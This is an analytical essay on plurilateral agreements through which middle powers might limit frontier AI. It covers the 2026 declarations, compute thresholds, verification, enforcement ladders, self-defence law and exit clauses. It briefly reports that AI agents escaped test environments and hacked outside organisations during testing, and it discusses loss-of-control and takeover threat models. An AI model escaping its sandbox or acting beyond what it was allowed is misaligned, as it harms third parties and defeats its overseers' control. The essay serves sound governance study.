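# Plurilateral AI agreements: why states would join and how they could check one another

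## What a plurilateral AI agreement is and what states have signed so far

A plurilateral AI agreement is an agreement on artificial intelligence among a limited group of states, which others may be able to join later. The kind discussed here would limit how its members develop AI and would start without the United States and China. Its founders would be middle powers, a loose term for states that have real economic or diplomatic weight but are not among the largest. Canada, Germany, Japan and Singapore are typical examples.

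The states that would bind themselves do little of the AI work they want to limit, so the idea depends on why any of them would join and how members could check that the others were keeping the rules. As of early December 2026, no group of states is known to have concluded a binding agreement of this kind. So far there are a few declarations, a treaty on a related subject and a British plan.

### Kinds of agreement

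A plurilateral agreement has more than two parties but is designed to work without every state joining. A bilateral agreement has only two parties. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* of November 2026, for example, the British and Norwegian ministers responsible for AI undertook to explore joint work on computing infrastructure, defence and the testing of AI models. A universal agreement, such as the United Nations Charter, is open to every state and aims to include them all. A universal agreement that fails to attract every state does not become plurilateral, because its founders did not design it for a limited membership. The term "plurilateral" is most common in trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, for example, binds only those WTO members that have chosen to join it.

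Whether an agreement is legally binding does not depend on how many states join it. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and its parties must perform it in good faith. Typically, negotiators settle a text, governments sign it, each state ratifies it by its own constitutional procedure, and the treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. If one party seriously breaches the treaty, the others gain legal remedies, which can include suspending their own performance.

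A political declaration creates no legal duty, so a government that ignores one risks only its reputation. This makes declarations easy to sign, and they can attract states with very different interests. For example, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety ‘Bletchley Declaration’* (2023).

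A technical standard is a document that fixes how to do or measure something, such as which tests an AI model should face before release. Experts usually write it, and it stays voluntary until a law, contract or treaty refers to it. A treaty that limits AI would need such standards. If its members agreed to train no model above a certain size but had no common method of counting, two members could measure the same training run differently, and each could sincerely accuse the other of cheating.

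### Compute, frontier AI and superintelligence

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. A training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), and a FLOP threshold is a legal limit stated as such a total. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. If a chip rated at $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, reaching the threshold takes $10^{25} / (4 \times 10^{14}) = 2.5 \times 10^{10}$ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days. That is a month's work for 10,000 chips. People who want to limit AI often focus on compute because an installation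 of that size is expensive, uses a lot of power and is much harder to hide than an algorithm.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. When Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, its government described them as "highly capable general-purpose AI models that can perform a wide variety of tasks" (Context, *Britain's AI Summit*). Neither definition includes a number, and the most capable models keep changing, so a rule about "frontier models" will cover different systems every year unless its drafters tie the term to something measurable. States made two declarations on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, and both use the term without a measurable definition.

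Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it. Several proposed international agreements aim to prevent it altogether. Much of the worry concerns one route to it, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. At the end of November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote that this prospect had come much closer in recent months, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also said it was highly uncertain about where the present course leads. A state could confirm that ASI existed only after somebody had built it, so a ban would have to apply to something earlier that inspectors can measure.

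### Why a state without frontier developers might want limits

A state with no frontier developer has little AI development of its own to limit, but its hospitals and ministries run on the same networks as everyone else's. In September 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported international safeguards because the risks cross borders. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, in The Straits Times, reported his remark alongside that summer's incidents. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had hacked outside organisations during testing. Nobody intended these attacks, and a similar accident could harm a state that had no say over the test.

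Deliberate attacks are a related worry. The best-known recent case is a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the attack's speed and nature pointed to the use of AI tools. The investigation was still open and nobody had established who was responsible, according to *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (International Business Times UK).

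Concern about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is based more on forecasts than on incidents. In its letter, as quoted by The Straits Times, the AI Security Institute said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If that is right, a failure in one country's laboratory would put every other country at risk, including those that gained nothing from the laboratory's work.

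States may also join to avoid depending on a dominant power. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that if states without frontier models adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplying state can exploit its position, for instance by restricting service, withholding the best capabilities or taking data. They also argue that states that hold off on adopting these systems fall behind economically and militarily.

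The argument about dependence is serious, but it does not obviously lead to limits. Abecassis and colleagues recommend that such states pool their computing power and talent to build their own frontier models. A government that worries mainly about dependence may well want more frontier AI, provided it is built at home. Canada has both invested in domestic AI and supported an international statement on safety. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, shortly before he joined an international declaration on AI safety in November 2026, as Global News reported in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Limits that bound only the members could make their dependence worse. A government worried about dependence would have reason to accept them only if the agreement also affected the leaders in AI or gave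 its members something they could not get alone.

### Who controls the compute

Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent in November 2025, with 15 per cent for China and 5 per cent for the European Union, which leaves about 5 per cent for all other states. If every state except the United States and China joined an agreement and fully complied, it would cover about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

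These figures are rounded and a year old, in a fast-growing industry. They also record who controls the machines rather than where the machines are. Norway can regulate a data centre on its territory even if an American company owns it, so the share that members could regulate may be somewhat larger than a tenth. It would have to be much larger to change the conclusion that middle powers cannot slow frontier AI development by restraining themselves, and that their agreement would have to change what outsiders do.

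### The declarations of autumn 2026

The text with the most middle powers behind it, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), began as messages between leaders. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, recalled that Carney replied to his message within ten minutes to say Canada would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek retelling of a Wall Street Journal report. Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published the call on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. It has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign,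 and The Jakarta Post noted that Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing.

The Call stayed open for endorsement. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries and the Commission on the Dutch government's version a day later. Leaders from 31 countries then took part in an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (Calea Europeană, 2026), though taking part did not amount to endorsing the Call.

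Strictly speaking, the signatories took on no commitments; they "call for" action by others or by governments in general. They ask companies to develop safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

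The leaders behind the Call want companies to be subject to binding safety measures, as The Jakarta Post reported, but none of them promised to pass a law that would bind a company. Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), noted that they specified no thresholds and created no agency or testing regime. Even if the institution were created, crossing a threshold would only lead to a meeting. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as A News reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, but inspection under the Call is several steps away. States would have to explore an institution, agree to create it, and then decide what "enable verification" allows it to do. Chatham House, in *Can the UK drive middle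 power coordination on AI?* (2026), called the statement "just a call to action", but also saw it as a promising sign that middle powers are building the means to coordinate.

Seven weeks later, some of the same governments went further. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that signed on 9 November. Of the governments, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had already backed the Call, while Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone were not among its first signatories. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. (Early press counts differ; BetaKit reported six governments and ten companies in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.) The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

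In this text the signatories "commit", and some of the commitments are substantive. They are to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments are to give whistleblowers confidential channels, and developers are to disclose the capabilities and known risks of their models. But the text has no cap, right of inspection or penalty, which are the provisions that matter in an agreement to limit development, and the nearest clause to each falls well short.

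The closest thing to a cap is the developers' commitment to have mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". The text doesn't specify when a company must use them, and it sets no limit on compute or capability.

Developers agree to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. Each country's own authorities are responsible for oversight. French officials may examine Mistral, but the declaration gives a Norwegian official no right to enter a French data centre or to check whether the French officials did their job. The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and they recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents, including between governments. They leave open whether a new cooperation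 mechanism would help, and they give no government the right to check what another reports.

The text sets no consequences for a government that signs and then does nothing. In the passage closest to a penalty, governments recognise that their laws should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. That liability would be a matter between a company and the people it harmed.

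The declaration is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without "teeth" and regulators to follow up. He is clearly right that the text lacks enforcement. The declaration may still be useful groundwork, since states that intend to check one another's models later will need shared test methods, which take time to develop.

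### The military pledge and the Council of Europe convention

In February 2026 states met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series that the Netherlands began in 2023. Of the 85 countries present, 35 endorsed the final document, according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial. The United States and China did not. The document's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". The document covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit what anyone may build. It also has no legal force, and Horowitz and Kahn describe the summits' documents as "not enforceable" in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

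Horowitz and Kahn note that about sixty countries had endorsed each of the two earlier documents. Delegates told Reuters, Asia Financial's source, that some states hesitated this time because they did not know where relations between the United States and Europe were heading. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. Transatlantic relations and the concreteness of the document both changed between summits, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop. If Afina's explanation accounts for much of it, that is bad news for a binding agreement, which would have to be far more concrete than this one. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the governments' position as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each would be better off if all showed restraint but fears being the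 only one that does.

One existing text has the legal form of a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The United States was among the first to sign, so the convention was not a project of the middle powers alone. The parties undertake to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights and democratic processes, and each chooses how to address the risks from private companies. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to their national security activities. It also largely exempts research and development, which a limit on frontier AI would have to cover. The parties report to a joint conference on what they have done, and they settle disputes by negotiation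 or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention shows that states can agree on binding rules about AI, but these rules do not include a cap, inspections of one another or penalties.

### The British plan for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, for 2027. On the eve of his first speech to the UN, Andy Burnham said he would use the presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. His model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then carried out itself, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026).

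By the end of November the plan was called the Manchester Compact, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. The guardrails set no caps of any kind, and as with the Paris Declaration, experts would check companies but states would not check one another.

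Few people seem to know what form the compact will take. In early December, the Greek news site Enikos, retelling a Politico report, said some in the British government see it developing in two stages. Technical standards would come first, with AI companies largely supervising themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. One senior figure spoke of something close to a "coalition of the willing", which would amount to a plurilateral agreement under a G20 label.

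On 2 September, every G20 member endorsed the Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines in which they agree to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI, as Business Standard reported in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. A day earlier, Stan (2026) had reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye therefore supported the Principles on 2 September and the Call, with its proposed international institution, on 21 September. The two texts are not strictly contradictory, since the Call asks states only to explore the idea, but the four governments would probably have found it harder to support both if they had been treaties.

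The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham told the parliamentary committee that waiting until then to agree safeguards would be too late, according to Enikos. Jonathan Black, a former British negotiator at the G20, expected the outline of any deal to take shape in the preparatory meetings between December and March. The first real sign of whether anyone will propose a limit should therefore come then.

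## Proposals for limiting AI without the United States or China at first

No government has yet proposed a treaty text that would cap AI development, so the detailed designs come from researchers and campaigners. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a paper from late 2025, contains the fullest design that starts without the United States and China. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes it to Conjecture, an AI company, and ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Under the plan, middle powers would found a treaty on their own and then use it to press the United States and China to stop.

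### Why picking a side looks dangerous

The plan builds on *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), an earlier paper by the same authors. The paper predicts that if AI systems took over the steps that now hold back AI research, everything else would depend on how good a country's best AI is at that research. The country with the best system would improve it fastest and could use the result to gain overwhelming military power. Superpowers that understood this would race. One of them might win and dominate the world permanently. A country that saw itself losing might attack while it still could. Or the leader might lose control of its AI, possibly causing human extinction.

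A middle power is too weak to win the race to superintelligence or to stop it alone, but it can ally itself with a superpower, a strategy that has been called "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a devastating war on the way, and then respect its ally's sovereignty even though nobody could force it to. If each of these four steps had an 80 per cent chance of success, given the steps before it, the strategy would succeed about 41 per cent of the time ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). The 80 per cent figure is invented, but it shows that a strategy can be likely to fail even when each step is likely to succeed.

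It is less clear that a lead in AI would last. Suppose two developers have equal resources, one starts later, and each one's progress depends only on the capability $A$ of its own best system, so that $dA/dt = f(A)$ for both. The later developer then reaches each level of capability a fixed time $\tau$ after the leader, so $A_{\text{follower}}(t) = A_{\text{leader}}(t-\tau)$. Faster progress does not lengthen this delay, but it widens the gap in capability. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) takes the American lead over China to be about seven months. If capability doubled every year, a seven-month delay would put the leader ahead by a factor of $2^{7/12} \approx 1.5$. If automated research made it double every month, the factor would be $2^7 = 128$.

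Automation could turn a short lead into a decisive one, at least for a while. To make the lead permanent, the leader would need more chips than its rival or would have to cripple the rival's programme while ahead. Theft, copying or a plateau in progress would close the gap. The paper says that little can be forecast if progress levels off early, but it still predicts that middle powers would suffer, because foreign companies could automate much of their economies and leave them with little diplomatic leverage.

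The middle-power plan assumes that the winner of the race to superintelligence gets everything, which weakens its case to the superpowers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, finds that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest when the expected harm from losing control exceeds the benefit of winning, and that cooperation is more likely when the winner's advantage is smaller. The more convincingly the plan's supporters argue that superintelligence would bring total dominance, the more reason they give the United States and China to want it first. The danger of losing control is a better argument to put to a superpower. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, relies on it in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

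Other proposals try to make it safer for countries to accept American leadership in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could show, while it leads, that it would not dominate other countries. One precedent it cites is the Cold War, when American planners built nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war against the Soviet Union. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers help the United States in return for access to frontier AI. They would keep some leverage, such as factories and nuclear deterrents, and use it to ensure that a future superintelligence refuses to overpower them. These ideas depend on binding the leading country before it has superintelligence, because if the technology is as powerful as the proposals assume, no outside party could enforce the arrangements later.

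*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports much of this pessimism. It criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to win the AI race and then oversee an international safety regime. The paper argues that he seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war in the meantime, and that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

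If AI turns out to be a powerful but ordinary technology, alliance with a superpower looks much better. Chatham House describes a version in which a state commits fully to one superpower's AI systems in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Many governments already make similar bargains over defence. The case against such an alliance is therefore strong only for governments that take superintelligence seriously. Even they would have to compare its odds of success with those of the middle-power plan, which works only if enough states join, they stay together under pressure, and the superpowers give way.

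### What the members would agree to

The members would adopt inspections and limits on AI development, and would try to make everyone else adopt them too. For the limits, the proposal refers to a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. The proposal adds the pressure on outsiders.

Members would first put pressure on non-members through trade. They would control exports of AI hardware and software, making it harder for outsiders to train large models, and restrict imports of AI services, reducing what outsiders can earn from their models. The proposal cites as precedents the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both contain rules on what a party may supply to states outside the treaty.

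The import restrictions would hurt members as well. Nearly all frontier models come from American or Chinese companies, so a ministry or hospital in a member state could lose tools it already uses. The export controls would become less effective over time. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply parts of the chip industry that others cannot easily replace, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers will build domestic supply chains within a few years.

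If an outsider continues dangerous AI research, members next tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. Each penalty corresponds to a more dangerous kind of research than the one before.

The ladder makes sense given the paper's view of nuclear deterrence. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons and could threaten to use them against a superpower's AI programme. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* dismisses this threat as unreliable, because the line that triggers it would be unclear and it leaves no room for a limited response. A superpower could creep towards the line and doubt that anyone would start a nuclear war over one more training run. A government might actually carry out a threat to embargo chips.

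The members still have to know which step an outsider has reached. Inspectors can enter data centres in countries that have accepted the rules, but they could not enter a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, so the coalition would have to rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and whatever the developers publish. Two governments could easily read the same evidence differently, especially if one of them sells a lot to the country under suspicion.

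This is partly why the plan makes members escalate together. The agreement would specify in advance which kinds of research are forbidden and the penalty for each. If an outsider did forbidden research, every member would impose the same penalty at the same time. Outsiders would know what to expect, and no member would face retaliation alone. Without such a rule, each government would prefer that another act first. The plan's first version does not deal with a superpower that presses members one at a time, as its authors have acknowledged. They suggest very heavy penalties for a member that gives in. Ensuring that members carry out joint penalties is a separate and difficult problem.

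The agreement would take effect once its signatories represent at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. These thresholds are meant to make the coalition large enough to hurt a superpower without needing one as a founder. Before the agreement takes effect, states could show one another that they are serious by signing, without entering a trade war they would probably lose. As more countries joined, those outside would lose more by staying out. The aim is for one superpower eventually to join in order to isolate its rival, which would then have little choice but to follow.

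If a superpower's leaders believed that superintelligence was two years away, they might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at permanent victory. The authors admit that economic isolation may fail in that case and that the coalition would need more extreme measures.

Leicht praises the paper's honesty about what its proposal would require, but concludes that winning support for it would be impossible. He calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and adds that any member could gain greatly by defecting. The autumn declarations show that he may have underestimated how many governments will speak in favour of controls. His objection still largely stands, though, because signing the declarations required almost no sacrifice.

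### Self-defence against a research programme

Under the plan's most extreme clause, members would recognise that some AI research is dangerous enough to be an imminent threat "tantamount to an armed attack". In extreme cases, they could claim a right to use force in self-defence against the country doing it.

The wording follows from the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it will not authorise force against either. The remaining legal basis for force is Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council immediately.

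In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. It also held that a state may defend another only if the victim considers itself attacked and asks for help. Any response must be necessary to deal with the attack and proportionate to that purpose.

States and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state may strike before it is attacked. The classic test comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces destroyed it in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers think the UN Charter abolished any right to act first. Others think a right along Webster's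 lines survives in customary law, which is unwritten law based on what states do and accept as binding. Some governments take a looser view of when an attack is imminent. Britain, for instance, said in 2017 that it would consider how grave and how likely the attack is, and whether there will be another chance to stop it.

This looser reading gives the plan its best legal argument. If nobody could resist a superintelligence once it existed, the last chance to act would come before anyone finished building it, and a government that waited until the need to act was "instant," as Webster required, would be too late.

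Most lawyers would probably still reject the claim. An AI-run cyberattack that killed people or destroyed a power grid could count as an armed attack, but training a model that might later carry one out is research. States have built nuclear weapons without anyone treating that as an attack. An imminent attack also requires someone who is about to attack, and the proposal's worst case includes an accident that the developer would want to avoid as much as anyone else. A strike would also be hard to call necessary while the coalition still had sanctions or embargoes it had not tried.

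The members also could not fix this by agreement among themselves. A treaty does not bind a state that has not accepted it, and under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The clause might stop members from condemning one another after a strike, but the target would still have the right to be free from attack and to defend itself against the members.

The closest precedent for an attack on an AI laboratory is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Israel argued that it had acted in self-defence against a future nuclear weapon, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. When Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, however, few governments objected, so the law may not be a reliable guide to how states would react.

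States might use force regardless of whether it was legal. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will attack rivals' data centres, by hacking or with missiles, rather than let them build superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft also warns that frightened states may take military action, and presents an agreement as a way to avoid this. But these arguments are mostly about great powers. Very few middle powers could attack an American data centre and survive the retaliation, so the self-defence clause would deter only if the other members' promises to support one another were credible.

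### The MIRI draft, led by the two superpowers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a coalition that begins with the United States and China. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could take new decisions only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the scheme from day to day, subject to a veto by either country. The Council could invite other states to its discussions and might later admit some as full members.

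The draft would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Developers had already exceeded the cap when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Older models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. Within 120 days, each party would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility that inspectors could enter.

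Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better training methods, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP five years from now would achieve what takes $3^5 = 243$ times as much computation today. A cap on computation alone would therefore slow progress for a while and then stop working. To check on research, states would interview scientists, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

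The middle-power plan suggests using Articles IV to IX of this draft as its verification rules. These articles cover training, chips and research, but they would need changes to fit a coalition without the superpowers. Article IV requires inspectors representing the United States and China to be present at the site and approve each monitored training run in writing. Article VI requires the consensus of the Executive Council for a transfer of chipmaking equipment. If Canada and Germany copied these rules word for word, the United States and China could decide what the two countries were allowed to train, despite being outside the coalition. The middle powers would need their own council and inspectors, and would have to agree on who controls both.

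Scher and colleagues do not expect every country to join. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China halted too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, someone else might reach the frontier in a couple of years. The halt therefore has to apply even in countries that do not join. A sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could attract most states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. It would deny chips to the rest, impose sanctions if necessary, and disrupt dangerous projects as a last resort.

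The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with 191 parties, is the obvious model, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has lived with these exceptions, but a single exception might make a ban on superintelligence fail completely. In *The Coalition*, a companion piece on precedents, MIRI likewise expects the United States and China to lead.

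This argument gives little support to the middle-power plan. MIRI's coalition can tolerate outsiders because it would include the countries with about nine-tenths of the world's AI compute, and the outsiders would be comparatively weak. The middle powers would start with only the remaining tenth and try to contain the countries that hold the rest. Scher and colleagues say that any viable agreement needs both the United States and China as parties. If they are right, the middle-power coalition could only be a means of getting those two countries to join an agreement.

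MIRI's design has a drawback for middle powers, too, because they would have to trust the United States and China with a veto over the entire system. That is much safer than trusting the owner of a superintelligence, since the agreement exists to prevent anyone from having one. But a government that wants a treaty to reduce its dependence on those two countries may not like the arrangement.

Agreements led by the United States and China can also set much looser limits. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, in which several companies would keep working towards superintelligence, but slowly, over perhaps a decade.

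### When the limits should end

MIRI wants the limits to last until superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. The possible conditions it suggests for lifting them include several years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and agreement among experts that the methods work. They also include strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

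Finke focuses on this question, assuming a cap on training compute signed by the NATO countries and China. Finke surveyed treaties including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly deal with what happens when a dissatisfied state wants to leave.

Governments may want the same limit for different reasons, which makes it hard to agree on when to raise it. A government that fears loss of control could agree to raise the cap once alignment research had matured. One that fears American dominance would object, since it worries about an AI that reliably obeys Washington. Companies with money at stake would also try to satisfy the wording of any condition without reducing the danger. Finke therefore ranks accuracy first, meaning that a condition should track the real level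 of risk. The members' sovereignty comes next, followed by the ease of telling whether they have met the condition, and then precedent.

Finke recommends limiting AI for a fixed period and waiting until the end of it to decide what must be true before development can safely continue. A new organisation, set up by the members at the start, would make that decision. A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If an outsider acquired enough chips to compete, members would learn of it and could leave before the new data centre opened. The notice period would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

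Four months makes sense when the leaders in AI are inside the agreement and worry about someone catching up. In a middle-power agreement, non-members would be ahead from the first day, so if their lead counted as an extraordinary event, every member could withdraw immediately. The general law of treaties wouldn't help either, because it usually lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it. Middle powers would need a different trigger, such as the failure of the United States and China to join by a certain date. That would give members the way out that Leicht says is missing, but the superpowers would also know how long they had to wait before members could leave.

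### Building frontier AI together instead

In their Oxford blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle powers build frontier models together, which is almost the opposite of limiting AI. A government could find this more attractive than a limit because it would gain laboratories, jobs and a product without having to provoke a superpower.

The two strategies conflict. A frontier model needs far more than the $10^{24}$ FLOP that MIRI would allow, so a state could not both keep to the cap and take part in a project to match the leaders. A joint project would probably also buy chips from Nvidia, an American company, while the coalition's trade restrictions could provoke retaliation from the United States. And a coalition building the technology itself would find it hard to persuade anyone else to stop. Leicht notes that AI safety advocates have similarly hesitated to support more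 computing power in Europe because it might add another competitor to the race.

States could try building a serious laboratory first and offering to close it later as part of a deal. The laboratory would give them something to trade, but by then they would have spent a lot of money on it, and the companies and researchers involved would lobby against closing it. States could also pool resources for work below the cap, such as building medical models or testing other people's systems, which would give them useful expertise but not much independence.

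Many people doubt that middle powers could catch up. Forethought recommends against trying. In *The AI Balance of Power*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asks whether national control of AI is a "pipe dream" for middle powers if development keeps demanding huge amounts of energy, chips and capital. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, would rather see middle powers form partnerships around what each does well. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

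The last of these suggestions is cheaper than the blueprint but no more compatible with the middle-power treaty. States that built their economies around other countries' frontier AI would have to keep buying it from the non-members whose services the treaty restricts.

The three designs that include a limit differ as follows.

| | Middle-power plan | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
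| Who joins first | Middle powers, with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | The United States and China | NATO countries and China, by assumption |
| What it limits | Dangerous AI research and training, under rules like MIRI's, plus AI trade with outsiders | Training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, large chip clusters outside declared sites, and research towards superintelligence | Computing power used for training |
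| Who checks | Inspectors under an adapted version of MIRI's rules | A technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, and national intelligence services | Left to other proposals |
| Penalty | Export controls, then sanctions, embargo and isolation, with a claim to self-defence in extreme cases | Export controls and sanctions, with disruption of projects as a last resort | Mainly loss of reputation |
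| How it ends | Pressure on outsiders stops when they accept the limits | When members judge development safe, possibly after decades | After a fixed period, on conditions that a new organisation sets; early withdrawal with four months' notice |

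## What the members could withhold from outsiders

Newer figures confirm how little members could slow frontier AI by limiting only themselves. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That leaves 18 per cent for all other states. (Abecassis and colleagues' figure of a tenth went by who controls the chips.)

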